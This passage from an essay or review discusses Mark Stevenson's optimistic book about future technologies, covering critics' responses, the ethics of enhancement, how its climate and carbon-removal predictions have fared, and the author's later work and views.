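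Stevenson bluntly tells Forces of Geek that there will be "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11" and that people will die, but that very likely "many, many more will be saved". The two examples are an odd match, since the Three Mile Island reactor failure in 1979 killed nobody directly, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate and killed nearly 3,000 people. A reader on Goodreads says that the book supports its confidence with history, in which disasters led to new laws and tighter regulation. This is a fair description of nuclear power and aviation. But people can learn from a disaster only if enough of them survive it, and researchers at the Oxford institute where Stevenson began his tour were studying disasters that might leave too few survivors.

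The idea of a dumb tool also overlooks the values that people design into their tools. In The Examined Life's *What myths are we telling ourselves about technology?*, the writer Tom Chatfield says a "delusion of neutrality" lets people avoid responsibility for those values. Email encourages more email, and cars create a demand for motorways. Stevenson could accept most of this, since designing a tool is also a choice, and Chatfield does not think that technology determines our future either.

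Enhancement is a harder case because the tool can change the person who judges how to use it. Stevenson says that "only you can let go of your values", which is true enough of a phone, but a drug could improve concentration and also make people care less about their friends. Someone who took it might be satisfied afterwards, but their satisfaction would prove little, because the drug would have altered the feelings that would have made the loss matter. Being able to stop taking the drug would not help someone who no longer wanted to stop.

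A defender could say that education and parenthood also change people's values, and that we let adults choose them. Other people can also tell us when we have changed for the worse. These are good points, and they suggest trying such drugs slowly, reversibly and with friends watching. The problem does not arise for every enhancement, since resistance to HIV does not affect a person's judgement. It is most serious for Kurzweil's merger, in which machines would eventually do most of the judging, and for embryos, which cannot choose.

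### Jokes, beliefs and farms

Some reviewers thought Stevenson was not serious enough. Stuart Kelly complained in the Scotsman of "inappropriate, wise-cracking levity throughout", and Marek Kohn wrote in the Financial Times that trivialities got in the way of the important details. Profile Books nevertheless quotes both newspapers in praise of the book, the Scotsman for its "dozens of laugh-out-loud moments". The jokes are partly a matter of taste, and Stevenson was writing for people who would not otherwise read about science. A Goodreads reader made the more damaging complaint that he explains the inventions without assessing how realistic the claims for them are.

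In Earthbound Report, Jeremy Williams objects to the book's priorities. He supports his complaint about culture and politics by citing North Korea, the American debate over stem cells and the British debate over genetically modified food. He cannot get excited about space travel while a billion people lack running water. He thinks the trouble comes "when we make it about an individual me", and he expects beliefs to matter more than technologies. This criticism fits transhumanism well, particularly in a book that starts with its author's life expectancy and ends with a part called "Me".

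It fits the climate and farming chapters less well. Stevenson attended the underwater cabinet meeting that the government of the Maldives held to draw attention to rising seas. He also visited Australian farmers who keep their livestock moving, as wild herds do, so that the grass recovers and the soil holds more water and carbon. The farming chapter was Williams's favourite. The method requires a different idea of how to farm rather than a new machine, and such an idea is close to what Williams means by a belief. However, Tara Garnett and colleagues (2017) estimated that better grazing could offset at most 60 per cent of the emissions from grazing animals.

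Enough time has also passed to test Stevenson's optimism about machines in the climate chapters. He visited Konarka, an American company that printed cheap plastic solar cells in an old Polaroid factory. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2012, a month before the British paperback came out. Stevenson was still right that solar power would become cheap, but this happened because the price of ordinary silicon panels fell by about 90 per cent over the decade.

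Carbon removal has gone more slowly. Klaus Lackner showed Stevenson a machine for taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lewis says Lackner needed $20 million to build a commercial prototype. Fifteen years later, Lapointe (2026) reports in *What Will It Actually Take to Scale Carbon Dioxide Removal?* that the industry still isn't ready. It would have to remove billions of tonnes to reverse global warming, and the world is not on track to stop adding more.

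### After the book

Stevenson now works on this problem himself. He co-founded CUR8, a carbon removal company, and the speakers' agency A-Speakers also lists him as a director at Oath, which works on soil health. His second book, *We Do Things Differently* (2017), is about people such as an urban farmer in Detroit and a nightclub owner who became a headmaster. In Metcalf's late 2019 interview, *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, he calls Silicon Valley "boring" and says that true innovation comes from people at the margins, a view quite different from Kurzweil's.

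He had also become gloomier, or at least more urgent. He told Metcalf that he was "possibilistic" rather than optimistic, and predicted a "bloodbath" during the transition to a sustainable world. He still distinguished, as he had in 2011, between a future that could be better and one that will be, but he put much more emphasis on how it could go wrong. According to A-Speakers' advertisement for one of his talks, he describes Covid as the beginning of a thirty-year "Long Emergency".

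Human enhancement has almost disappeared from Stevenson's public work. His current Profile Books biography mentions climate change, inequality, the retreat of democracy and the failure of markets to price risk, and none of his four A-Speakers talks is about transhumanism or longer lives. This does not show that he changed his mind, since he never campaigned for enhancement and a speaker's biography lists what clients want to hear about. Artificial intelligence remains more prominent. An undated Hay Festival listing has him discussing the "looming AI apocalypse" with the writer Timandra Harkness, but it does not give his views. As for his own body, he told Metcalf that he had started a fitness regime and meant to be in better shape at 50 than he was at 25.
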